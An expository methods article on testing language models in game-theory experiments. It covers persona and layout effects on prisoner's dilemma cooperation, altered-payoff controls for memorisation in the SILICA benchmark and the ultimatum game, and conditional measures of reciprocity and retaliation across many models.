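A persona that gives the player a goal changes which outcomes it is supposed to prefer, even though the printed payoffs stay the same. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a model told "You are selfish" should defect if it follows the instruction, and one told "You are cooperative" should cooperate. A difference in cooperation rates between the two prompts may therefore show only that the model follows instructions.

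Giving the model an identity, such as an age, a gender or an occupation, doesn't tell it what to aim for in the game. A model told that it is a nurse may choose as it predicts a nurse would, and a nurse might care about the other player. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the tester wanted from the persona.

A tester can write the same persona as a sentence, a list of bullet points or a table. Changing the layout leaves the persona's aim and identity the same, so the model has no new instruction to follow. If it plays differently anyway, the change is due to brittleness, meaning sensitivity to the form of the prompt.

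### Telling the player what to want

In a 2023 preprint, Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 prompts that described the player as altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish. A journal published a later version as *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2025). The model followed the altruistic and selfish descriptions to some extent, but it adjusted poorly to its partner. The preprint reported that it cooperated more with partners who defected than with partners who cooperated, which is the opposite of reciprocity. GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

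Bin Tareaf found a much larger effect in his tests of small open-weight models. Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a neutral persona and never with a self-interested one. Merely telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step had almost the same effect, so its apparent obedience to the persona may not have depended on the word "selfish". A tester can check this by adding an irrelevant persona of the same length, such as one about the player's favourite food.

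A selfish player sometimes has reason to cooperate. In the naming game, players gain by agreeing on a name, and the self-interested persona took Llama-3.1-8B from never reaching agreement to always reaching it. In a repeated dilemma, a selfish player may cooperate for a while if it expects the other to reciprocate.

The names of the moves also matter. If a prompt contains "You are cooperative" and a move called "Cooperate", a model can match the two words without using the payoffs. With neutral names, it has to work out from the payoffs which move is cooperative. Neutral names therefore make a better test, but a model may fail it by misreading the payoffs rather than by disregarding the persona.

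### Telling the player who it is

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, used the choices of 22 models to estimate how deeply each reasoned about its opponents. The researchers also added demographic traits to the prompts. GPT-4o appeared to reason more deeply with female traits than with male ones, and Gemma appeared to reason more deeply with a heterosexual identity than with other sexual orientations. Jia and colleagues interpret these differences as biases in the models.

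These shifts are harder to justify than extra generosity from a nurse. A model might suppose that a nurse cares about other people, but a player's gender or sexual orientation gives it no reason to be worse at working out what an opponent will do. However, depth is estimated from choices, so if an identity changes what the player wants, the player's choices can look less strategic even though the model reasons just as well. Stating the aim ("collect as many points as you can") under every identity would make that explanation less likely.

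The prompt should also make clear whether the opponent knows the player's identity. If the opponent knows, the player may reasonably expect different treatment; otherwise, the identity gives the player no information about what the opponent will do.

Replacing letters with personal names can give players identities that are easy to overlook. "Alice" suggests a woman and an English speaker, which "Agent A" does not. Bin Tareaf counts this replacement as a change of form, but it is safer to treat it as a change of content.

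### Changing only the layout

Bin Tareaf also moved the neutral persona from a sentence into a table. With the table, Qwen2.5-7B contributed 21 percentage points more of its endowment to the public good, or about 4 more of its 20 points per round.

Larger commercial models can be just as sensitive. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave players in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma a strategic persona that wanted to maximise its payoff. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

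GPT-5.2 also played against a program that always cooperated. Against this opponent, a player scores 3 points per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the model's average score depends only on how often it cooperated. GPT-5.2 scored 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so it must have almost always defected with the table and almost always cooperated with the paragraph. It scored 1.46 points less per round with the bullet list than with the table, so it cooperated about 73% of the time with the list.

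The gap between the paragraph and the bullet list was therefore about 27 points against this program and 76 points in self-play. Retaliation between the copies probably explains much of the difference, but self-play does not cause the whole effect, because a gap also appeared against the program.

A payoff-maximiser might cooperate throughout to avoid retaliation, or defect because the opponent never retaliates. Either strategy could be sensible, but a change in the persona's layout is no reason to switch between them. Ye and colleagues kept the persona's meaning fixed, which is a looser standard than keeping its wording fixed. Turning a paragraph into a table usually means cutting or rephrasing something, and a phrase such as "maximise payoff" may influence the model more when it stands alone in a cell. A stricter test would keep every word and change only the line breaks and bullet marks.

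The effect of layout depended on which part of the prompt changed. When the researchers changed how they presented the history of play to GPT-5.2, most shifts in cooperation were below 10 points. A model can also be stable under one kind of change but not another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the two largest layout effects here, but its overall cooperation rate varied least of the five models when Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties.

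### "Selfish" players that cooperate more

The overall cooperation rate stayed steady, but the difference between cooperative and selfish players reversed. In the ten-scale experiment, half of the players had the cooperative character line and half the selfish one, and no player saw its opponent's line. The table gives the cooperation rate of the cooperative players minus that of the selfish players, in percentage points. A negative number means the selfish players cooperated more. The last column shows a sixth model, which Han and colleagues reported separately because its provider had labelled it a preview.

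| Scale | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −21.1 | −17.2 | −33.5 | −90.1 | −45.4 | +55.2 |
| 0.1 | −23.2 | −9.8 | −57.8 | −92.2 | −42.8 | +60.2 |
| 0.25 | +20.6 | +1.5 | +12.2 | −81.1 | −26.3 | +64.0 |
| 0.5 | +20.0 | −2.6 | +23.4 | −76.8 | −48.4 | +67.0 |
| 1 | +17.9 | −5.3 | +24.1 | −70.2 | −32.3 | +69.3 |
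| 2 | +26.1 | +3.2 | +25.8 | −63.5 | −16.7 | +68.1 |
| 5 | +27.7 | +4.1 | +31.3 | −69.0 | −23.5 | +70.7 |
| 10 | +15.8 | +5.5 | +20.3 | −60.2 | −20.6 | +69.6 |
| 100 | +16.8 | −1.7 | +19.3 | −65.7 | −51.5 | +65.9 |
| 1000 | +21.1 | +10.0 | +23.0 | −56.6 | −23.4 | +69.2 |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, all five main models cooperated more as selfish players. From scale 0.25 upwards, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated less as selfish players, as instructed. GPT-5.4 Nano's gap in cooperation stayed in the same direction but shrank to an average of 1.8 points over the eight larger scales, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 never switched. Only the sixth model followed the instruction at every scale.

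Averaged over all scales, Qwen3 cooperated 79.8% of the time when given a selfish persona and 7.2% of the time when given a cooperative one. A selfish player might cooperate in the hope that the other player will reciprocate, but it is harder to explain why a cooperative player would defect.

Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story is ambiguous. A suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police, and cooperating with the police usually means confessing, which is the defecting move. The prompt calls the moves only Option A and Option B, so the model can't tell from their names which kind of cooperation the persona refers to.

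A model might also misread the penalties as rewards. It would then face the same kind of dilemma with the roles of A and B swapped, so a selfish player would pick B and a cooperative player would pick A. Because the program counts B as cooperation, it would record the persona effect backwards even though both players had followed their personas.

In the Arabic and Chinese templates, the faulty goal sentence about maximising a reward invites this reading. Each language's cooperation rate limits how much that language can contribute to the reversal. Because half of the players have each persona, an average rate of 70% allows a gap of at most 60 points between personas (100% for one and 40% for the other), and a rate of 100% allows none. At scale 10, Grok cooperated in practically every decision in English, French and Vietnamese, so its 20.6-point reversal must come almost entirely from Arabic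 and Chinese, where the gap has to average about 51 points. The same is true at scale 1000. In the Arabic and Chinese games at these two scales, Grok may have followed both its persona and the faulty goal sentence.

The two templates can't explain all the reversals. Even if Qwen3's gaps in Arabic and Chinese were as large as its rates allow, its reversal in the other three languages would still have to average more than 35 points at every scale. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's would have to average more than 60 points at scale 0.1. Claude's and GPT's reversals at the small scales are modest enough that Arabic and Chinese could account for all of them. But the faulty sentence also appears at larger scales, so it can't by itself explain why those reversals disappear there.

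The story doesn't change with the scale either, so its ambiguity is a better explanation for Qwen3, which is consistently backwards, than for Claude and Gemini, which switch. A penalty of 0.06 may look less like a punishment than a penalty of 6 does, and more like a score. If so, models would treat the numbers as rewards more often at small scales. Han and colleagues' data can't confirm this, but a tester could check it at scale 0.1, where all five models were backwards:

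- To test the penalty wording, replace each penalty with 1 minus that penalty and ask the player to collect as many points as possible. Mutual cooperation then pays 0.8 and mutual defection 0.4, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. This is the same game up to an added constant.
- To test the story's ambiguity, keep the penalties and change the line to "You are cooperative towards the other player".
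- To test whether the models failed to identify the cooperative move, keep the original line and add a sentence stating which option is better for both players if both pick it.

### Checking the direction in every version

Before running a persona test, the tester should work out from the payoffs which way each persona should shift play. The single-round prisoner's dilemma gives a clear prediction for both the "selfish" and the "cooperative" persona. The tester then runs both personas in every payoff-equivalent version, changing the payoff scale, the order and names of the moves, and the layout of the persona. Each version also needs runs without a persona. Han and colleagues did no such runs, so their results can't show whether "selfish" raised cooperation or "cooperative" lowered it.

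The gap between the personas should have the predicted sign in every version, and the tester should report each gap separately. Averaged over the ten scales, the gap is +12 points for Claude and +9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. From these averages alone, a tester would conclude that both models follow the persona, but for each model the gap has the opposite sign at two scales.

A model that obeys the persona would show a gap in the predicted direction in every version, although the size of the gap may still vary with the wording. A gap that is reversed in every version, like Qwen3's, suggests that the model consistently misunderstands the persona or the payoffs, and clearer wording may fix it. If the gap changes direction between versions, the model's response to the instruction depends on features that should not matter, so a persona doesn't reliably make the model more selfish or more cooperative,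 even if it does in the first version tested.

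## Changing the payoffs under familiar words

The tests so far change the description and keep the payoffs fixed, so play should ideally stay the same. But a model that defects in every game, as GPT-3.5 nearly did, passes all of these tests without using the payoffs.

To control for this problem, researchers can keep the familiar description of a game but change the payoffs so that the well-known answer no longer earns the most points. If a model still gives that answer, it may be repeating something it learned in training, reacting to the words, or pursuing something other than points. A model that changes its answer has at least taken the new payoffs into account.

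### Four versions of each game

Bin Tareaf built this control into SILICA, which has four versions of each game:

1. the original description and payoffs;
2. a new story and new names for the moves, with the original payoffs;
3. new wording and shifted numbers;
4. altered payoffs, under which the result known from human experiments is no longer profitable.

If unfamiliar wording causes a model's mistakes, its play should change in the second version. If a model only repeats the famous result, it should play the fourth version the same way as the first.

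The payoffs change differently in each game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes the dominant move in every round. In the game where players request between 11 and 20 points, the bonus goes to a player who exceeds the other's request instead of undercutting it. The naming game rewards pairs for choosing different names. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing.

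### When rejection pays 40

In the usual ultimatum game, people often reject offers below about a third of the sum. A model could have learned this threshold from descriptions of the experiments. If the rules change so that the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, a responder who wants the most points should reject every offer below 40. The table compares this calculated threshold with the remembered one, which is about 30 when the sum is 100 points.

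| Offer | Gain from rejecting | Remembered threshold | Calculated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | Reject | Reject |
| 20 | 20 | Reject | Reject |
| 25 | 15 | Reject | Reject |
| 30 | 10 | Reject | Reject |
| 33 | 7 | Accept | Reject |
| 37 | 3 | Accept | Reject |
| 40 | 0 | Accept | Either |
| 45 | −5 | Accept | Accept |
| 50 | −10 | Accept | Accept |

The two responders differ only on offers of 33 and 37. In Bin Tareaf's original design, each model received offers from a copy of itself, and seven of nine models never faced an offer between 30 and 40. A proposer who understands the altered game has no reason to make such an offer, because a responder who wants points would reject it. This kind of experiment therefore reveals less about the responder when the proposer plays better.

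Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule that presented every model with the nine offers in the table, 20 times each, in both the original and the altered game. The twelve models responded as follows:

- R1-Distill rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above.
- Qwen3-14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33, and Qwen2.5-7B raised its threshold from 33 to 40.
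- Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the original game. In the altered game, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points.
- Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10, and Mistral lowered its threshold from 50 to 45, although a payment for rejecting is a reason to reject more.
- Three models did not move their thresholds.
- Three models had no threshold in the altered game. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers in both versions, even offers of 10 when rejection paid 40. Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 rejected offers too rarely and irregularly to show a threshold.

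Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill as correct, which may be slightly harsh. Qwen3-32B's threshold of 30 is the highest offer it rejected. If Qwen2.5-7B's threshold of 40 is also the highest offer it rejected, that model lost nothing by its threshold, because accepting and rejecting 40 give the same payoff.

R1-Distill is also the only one of the twelve models trained to reason in writing before it answers. The Qwen3 models have an optional reasoning mode, but Bin Tareaf switched it off. Running Qwen3-32B with that mode on and off would show whether reasoning makes the difference, which we can't tell from R1-Distill alone.

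A single score would have hidden most of these patterns. Suppose a tester scores a responder by the share of the nine offers it handles correctly, treating acceptance as correct at 40. Accepting everything scores 33% and rejecting everything scores 67%. Using the remembered threshold scores 78%, because it is wrong only at 33 and 37. Under SILICA's general rule, a model that scores 70% or more is classified as following the payoffs, so a responder who used the remembered threshold would pass. Testers should report the rejection rate at each offer.

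### A generous responder with the same threshold

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised threshold. But people show this threshold in the original game, so if Qwen3-32B had memorised the human result, the threshold should have appeared there first, and it did not.

Concern for the proposer could also produce the pattern. Suppose the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, as in the usual game, and the responder values each of the proposer's points at 0.12 of its own. Accepting 33 leaves the proposer with 67 and is worth 33 + 0.12 × 67, or about 41, slightly more than the 40 from rejecting. Accepting 30 is worth 30 + 0.12 × 70 = 38.4, so the responder rejects it. In the original game, the same responder accepts every offer. If Qwen3-32B also accepted every offer there, mild concern for the proposer would explain its play in both versions without any memory of the experiment.

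A tester can separate the explanations by paying the proposer 60 after a rejection. The two players then receive 100 points in total whatever the responder does, so the mildly generous responder also rejects offers of 33 and 37. A responder with a remembered threshold still accepts them. The tester can also change the responder's payment for rejecting to 20. A calculated threshold then falls to 20, and only a responder with a remembered threshold still rejects an offer of 25.

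### Defecting in the last round

Qwen3-32B's play in the altered prisoner's dilemma is harder to explain without memory. Cooperation was the dominant move in all ten rounds. The model never defected in the first nine, but it defected in the last round in 32% of games. Three of the ten models with usable data defected in the last round with no incentive to.

In the ordinary repeated dilemma, a player can defect in the last round without risking retaliation, but in the altered game defecting loses the player points in every round, including the last. Random mistakes would be spread over all ten rounds. The model's mistakes are concentrated in the last one, which suggests that it learned a pattern from the ordinary game and applied it in a game where it reduces its score.

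Playing to beat the other player might have the same effect. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, noticed that models often defected to outscore the other player, even in harmony games where this hurt both. If a defector still outscores a cooperating opponent in SILICA's altered game, a competitive player would wait until the last round to defect. Cera Palatsi and colleagues addressed this competitiveness by stating in the prompt that each player's prize depends only on that player's own points, and an altered-payoff test should include such a sentence.

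When the naming game was changed to reward players for choosing different names, the models still tended to agree on one. Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. But it also suggests that the models were not responding to the payoffs, because players who followed the new rewards would have stopped agreeing.

### Knowing the experiment's name

In a recognition probe, testers ask a model, outside the game, to name the experiment that a set of instructions comes from. In SILICA, a model's answer to the probe predicted none of its behaviour in the games. This result gives testers no reason to trust the play of models that fail the probe more than the play of models that pass it.

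This makes sense, because knowing a game's name is different from using a remembered answer. An economist who recognises the ultimatum game can still see that rejection now pays 40. A model that can't name the game may still have picked up the habit of rejecting low offers, from many texts that don't name it either. With only twelve models, a weak link could have gone undetected, but the probe can't replace a test with altered payoffs.

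### Swapping "cooperate" and "defect"

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, made a different change. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, played the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma 20 times in each version. The payoffs were years in prison, so lower numbers were better.

| Your years in prison | Standard version | "Flipped" version |
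|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 5 | 0 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 1 |

Ong describes the change as flipping the rewards and penalties. In effect, this only swaps the names of the two moves. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma with equivalent payoffs, but the dominant move is now called "cooperate", and both players do better if both choose "defect" than if both choose "cooperate".

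In the flipped version, "cooperate" is the dominant move of a single round, so choosing it is not in itself a mistake. A player who hopes for reciprocity should start with "cooperate" in the standard version and "defect" in the flipped one, while a player who treats the round as the only one should choose "defect" in the standard version and "cooperate" in the flipped one. Either player should change words when the payoffs are swapped, so a model that says "cooperate" in both versions isn't following the payoffs.

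Ong ran this comparison with three wordings. The first calls the game an iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the second drops the name but keeps the prisoners, "cooperate" and "defect". In the third, neutral wording, the moves become X and Y, the years in prison become dollars lost, the prisoners become players and the game becomes a "competition". The table gives the percentage of first rounds in which the model chose "defect" (or Y), in the standard version and then in the flipped one.

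| Model | Named dilemma | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0 → 0 | 0 → 35 | 5 → 100 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0 → 0 | 0 → 70 | 25 → 70 |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 0 → 0 | 10 → 15 | 11 → 75 |
| Mistral-Nemo, immediate answer | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 90 |

Both models always chose "cooperate" when the prompt named the game, but almost never did with the neutral wording.

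GPT-4o's written reasoning shows one way memory can interfere. The model still identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma after the name was removed. In the example Ong prints, it correctly stated the flipped version's outcomes when both players choose the same move, but it gave a lone defector 0 years, the textbook value, instead of the 5 given in the prompt. Replacing the prompt's payoff with the textbook one is better evidence of retrieval than a cooperation rate.

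Reasoning helped GPT-4o with the neutral wording but seems to have hurt it here. GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 7 of 20 runs with reasoning and 14 of 20 without, but with so few runs this difference is only suggestive.

The order of the rules casts some doubt on the success of the neutral wording. Each prompt first describes the outcome in which both players lose least, which mentions X in the standard version and Y in the flipped version. A model that picked the first move mentioned would reverse its choice completely without comparing payoffs. Describing the outcomes in the same order of moves in both versions would fix this. The neutral wording also changed so much at once that the experiment can't show whether the word "cooperate", the prison story or something else had kept the models from adapting.

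### Two altered dilemmas

Five of SILICA's twelve models cooperated in every round of the ordinary dilemma. Such models can pass a test that makes cooperation dominant even if the new payoffs don't affect their choices. A tester therefore needs a second change in which "defect" gives the best payoff. The following payoffs do this with simple numbers.

| Your payoff | Ordinary dilemma | Cooperation pays | Defection pays |
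|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the middle version, each player gets 1 point plus 1 for every player who cooperates. In the last, each gets 1 point plus 1 for every player who defects. In each version, the best move is the same whether a player is selfish or generous, and whether the game is played once or repeatedly. Neither player can get ahead of the other, because both always receive the same amount. A wrong answer therefore can't be explained by generosity, a wish to beat the other player, or planning for later rounds.

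The prompt should keep the title, the story and the words "cooperate" and "defect". A model that follows the payoffs will cooperate in the middle version and defect in the last. A model that always picks the same word will get one version entirely right and the other entirely wrong. A tester who averaged the two scores would see 50% and might mistake this fixed habit for guessing.

### The case for calculation

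"Memorisation" can mean remembering an answer, such as "reject offers below 30", or a method, such as comparing the offer with what rejection pays. Changing the payoffs exposes a remembered answer because the model gives the same answer despite the new numbers. A remembered method gives the right result with any numbers, which for most practical purposes is as good as working the problem out afresh.

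In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue that models reason about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They entered models in tournaments against ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat. The prompt stated the probability that the match would end after each round. The table gives cooperation rates, in per cent, for the newer Google and OpenAI models.

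| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 |

The payoffs were 3, 0, 5 and 1 throughout, so the tournaments don't test whether a model follows the numbers in the payoff table. But the chance of another round is also part of the payoff structure, and cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat only if that chance is at least two thirds. It is 90% and 75% in the first two rows and 25% in the last. Gemini switched to defection only when the chance fell below two thirds, which no single remembered move can explain. GPT-4o mini cooperated most at 25%, where cooperation made the least sense. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but a gap of 93 points between the models is too large to be explained by luck in the matches.

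They give three reasons for favouring reasoning over memorisation as the explanation. The weakest is that the models faced situations absent from the literature, such as matches against other language models and against programs that choose partly at random. A short rule such as tit-for-tat can also handle opponents its author never imagined, and it does no reasoning.

Models trained on much the same literature also played in very different styles, which rules out one shared script. Each model could still have a script of its own, and GPT-4o mini's steady cooperation looks very much like one. SILICA's models differed too, some because they accepted or rejected nearly everything.

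The explanations that the models wrote before each move are more persuasive. Before one of its rare cooperative moves in the 75% condition, Gemini calculated that the match would last four rounds on average. The correct figure is 1.33, and four would be right for a 25% chance of ending. Gemini then argued for cooperation as a long-term investment and cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that the written calculation shaped the move, and the error fits the choice. But Gemini also praised tit-for-tat in standard phrases from the literature, so its explanation combined remembered advice with fresh arithmetic. Gemini could also have been applying a textbook lesson, that cooperation needs a long future, to the stated probability.

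### Hundreds of payoff tables

Cera Palatsi and colleagues varied the payoff table. They fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation at 10 and mutual defection at 5, then varied the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 10 and the lone defector's from 5 to 15, in whole numbers, to produce 121 single-round games. More than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played these games in an earlier experiment. Three small open-weight models played each game 20 times. The moves had neutral names, which the researchers assigned at random.

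Llama-3.1-8B's cooperation rates correlated with human rates at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. Game theory's predictions correlated with the human rates at only 0.78. Qwen2.5-7B's rates, by contrast, followed the theory, correlating with its predictions at 0.93. Neither model could have produced its result if it had ignored the payoffs.

SILICA also tested both models. Llama-3.1-8B showed no threshold in the altered ultimatum game, and Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in every round of the ordinary dilemma. The method of questioning probably explains part of the contrast. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, Llama's cooperation looked almost random. The human-like pattern emerged after they asked for long answers, guided Llama through a comparison of the outcomes, and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic and make Llama try again.

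This procedure also limits the claim. The researchers chose the guiding prompt and the filter's instructions that produced the most cooperation in games where the lone cooperator gets at least as much as the lone defector. Cooperation is the sensible choice in such games among the original 121, so Llama's success there is partly a result of this selection. They didn't select for its lower cooperation in games where betraying a cooperator earns more than mutual cooperation. The correlations apply to the model combined with this prompt and filter, and a user who simply asks the model for a move will get different results.

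To check for memorisation, the researchers added 320 games that people had not played, with payoffs of 0 to 20 for the lone cooperator and the lone defector. Llama largely kept to the same pattern. It can't have memorised human results for these games because none existed, so this is strong evidence against a stored answer for each game. It is weaker evidence against a learned rule, because only the numbers were new, and the training data probably covered all the kinds of game involved. Cera Palatsi and colleagues registered a plan for testing these games on people, but they had no human results to compare with Llama's, so the prediction about how people would play is still open.

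The new games also exposed a weakness in Llama, whose choices looked random when the lone cooperator and the lone defector both got less than 5. If both get 1, for example, cooperating earns more on average when the other player's chance of cooperating is above 4 in 13 (about 31%), so even a player who thinks the other is tossing a coin should cooperate. Llama's rule evidently did not extend to games this different from the originals.

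Newer models that reason before answering do better when a change in payoffs clearly favours one move. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used matching pennies, in which one player, Row, wins if the two choices match and the other, Column, wins if they don't. The usual advice is to choose at random. When a change to one of Row's prizes made Top, one of Row's two moves, more attractive, Gemma 4 with reasoning was tested on 72 versions of the prompt, and for 65 of them it chose Top in all 40 replies. Across twelve wordings, the choices of three frontier models with reasoning varied about as much as expected from chance alone.

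Most models responded much less to the change when they had to answer immediately. The change does not alter Column's own prizes, so Column has to foresee its effect on Row and move away from Left. Qwen3.8 still chose Left in 56% and 52% of replies at two prize sizes, and Nemotron in 55% and 54%. Gemma 4 moved partway, choosing Left in 33% and 29%. As with R1-Distill, whether a model follows altered payoffs seems to depend heavily on whether it reasons first.

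### Games that no text describes

To tell whether a model is remembering a method or calculating afresh, researchers need a game whose solution it has never read. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes such a test as part of a theory of how models and people differ. According to Teo, people depart from the textbook solution because they can only do a limited amount of mental work. Teo argues that models retrieve the textbook solution of a famous game, which lets them avoid that work and the human errors that come with it. In a new game they would have to calculate, and they should then make their own errors, which reflect similar games in their training data.

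Before any model plays the new game, the tester has to commit to it and should check that its payoff structure and names don't appear in large public collections of training text, such as web crawls and game theory course material. Without this check, anyone could explain a good result afterwards by supposing that the solution was in the training data. If models still made the same kinds of errors as people in the new game, that would count against Teo's theory.

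Teo presents no data. Bin Tareaf's claim that SILICA carries out this design is only partly right, because SILICA alters famous games, whereas Teo asks for games that the tester has checked are new. A search for matching text would miss a game described with a different story or units, and outsiders can't search the full training data of most commercial models.

The theory also has to state in advance what a model will retrieve. For the ultimatum game, the literature contains both the textbook solution, which is to accept any positive offer, and the finding that people reject low ones. Teo expects models to retrieve the textbook solution, while Bin Tareaf looked for the human threshold. Someone who could choose between them after seeing the results could attribute both Qwen3-8B's 540 acceptances and Qwen3-32B's threshold of 30 to memory.

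## Measuring reciprocity, retaliation and the size of a shift

A cooperation rate measures how often a player cooperates, but not what each move responded to. In a repeated game, a new wording could make a model that repays cooperation and punishes defection start ignoring its opponent, yet leave its cooperation rate at 50%. Testers therefore need to measure how a player responds to the previous round. They also need to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

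### The four outcomes of a round

A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways: both players cooperate, only the other player defects, only the player being measured defects, or both defect. For each outcome, the tester calculates how often the player cooperated in the next round. If a model cooperated while the other player defected in 40 rounds, and it cooperated again after 10 of them, its chance of cooperating after that outcome is 25%.

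The next table gives these chances as percentages for four simple rules. The softer tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move 70% of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. The last column shows the cooperation rate in a long game against an opponent who tosses a coin every round.

| Rule | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the player defected | Both defected | Cooperation rate |
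|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Softer tit-for-tat | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Reciprocity is the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, minus the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Averaged over the player's own last move, it is 100 percentage points for tit-for-tat, 40 for the softer version and 0 for the last two rules. A wording that moved a model from the first row to the last would remove all of its reciprocity but leave its cooperation rate unchanged.

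Retaliation is the chance of defecting after only the other player defected. Forgiveness can mean cooperating straight after the other player defects, as the softer tit-for-tat does 30% of the time, or retaliating at first but cooperating again once the other player cooperates, as strict tit-for-tat does. The third column measures the second kind of forgiveness. It separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger, a rule that cooperates until the other player defects once and then always defects. Grim trigger's chances of cooperating are 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%.

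A tester can estimate how likely a model is to cooperate after a given outcome only if that outcome occurs. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so their games contain no information about retaliation. An opponent that defects in a scheduled round provides some of this information. The tester can also put an invented history in the prompt and ask for the next move, though the model may then be reacting to moves it would never have made itself.

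### Retaliation after a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used an opponent of this kind, programmed to defect in the first round and cooperate in the other nine. The game was a prisoner's dilemma with ten announced rounds and neutral letters for the moves. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 0. The table shows how GPT-4, a model from 2023, played against this program and three others.

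| Opponent | Rounds in which GPT-4 cooperated | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 10 | 80 |
| Defects in the first round only | 1 | 90 |
| Always defects | 1 | 45 |
| Another copy of GPT-4 | 10 | 80 |

GPT-4 cooperated until its opponent defected and then never cooperated again, which is the grim trigger strategy. Its response to cooperation therefore depended on its own last move. Against the first two opponents combined, the other player cooperated in 17 rounds. GPT-4 cooperated after all 9 of those in which it had also cooperated, and after none of the 8 in which it had defected. Ignoring its own last move would give a cooperation rate of 53% (9 of 17), which looks like indecision.

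GPT-4 earned 90 points by retaliating against the one-time defector, and would have earned 72 if it had gone back to cooperating after the first round. But it was not simply maximising its score, because it could have earned 100 points by always defecting against the program that always cooperates.

To check whether the wording caused this behaviour, Akata and colleagues randomised the order of the options, changed the letters, and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, an explicit goal, longer games and numbers written as text. They concluded that no single feature of the prompt explained GPT-4's reluctance to forgive. In the combinations of letters and units that they plotted, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds, except in two combinations that used coins. Those exceptions deserve more attention than the paper gives them, because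 changing the letters or units gives a player no reason to forgive.

GPT-4 began to cooperate again after the defection when the researchers added one sentence saying that the other player could make mistakes. This is a content change with a sensible effect, because a mistake is weaker evidence of the opponent's future moves than a deliberate defection. When they told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which is the best response to that strategy.

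### Inferring a rule from play

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, calculated conditional rates for 25 models from ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Three of the models had nearly the same cooperation rate. The table gives their rates in per cent.

| Model | Cooperation rate | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
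|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 reciprocated more than twice as strongly as the other two, with a 63-point difference between the last two columns, compared with 24 and 28. Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse of reciprocity, cooperating less often after cooperation (14.3%) than after defection (22.2%).

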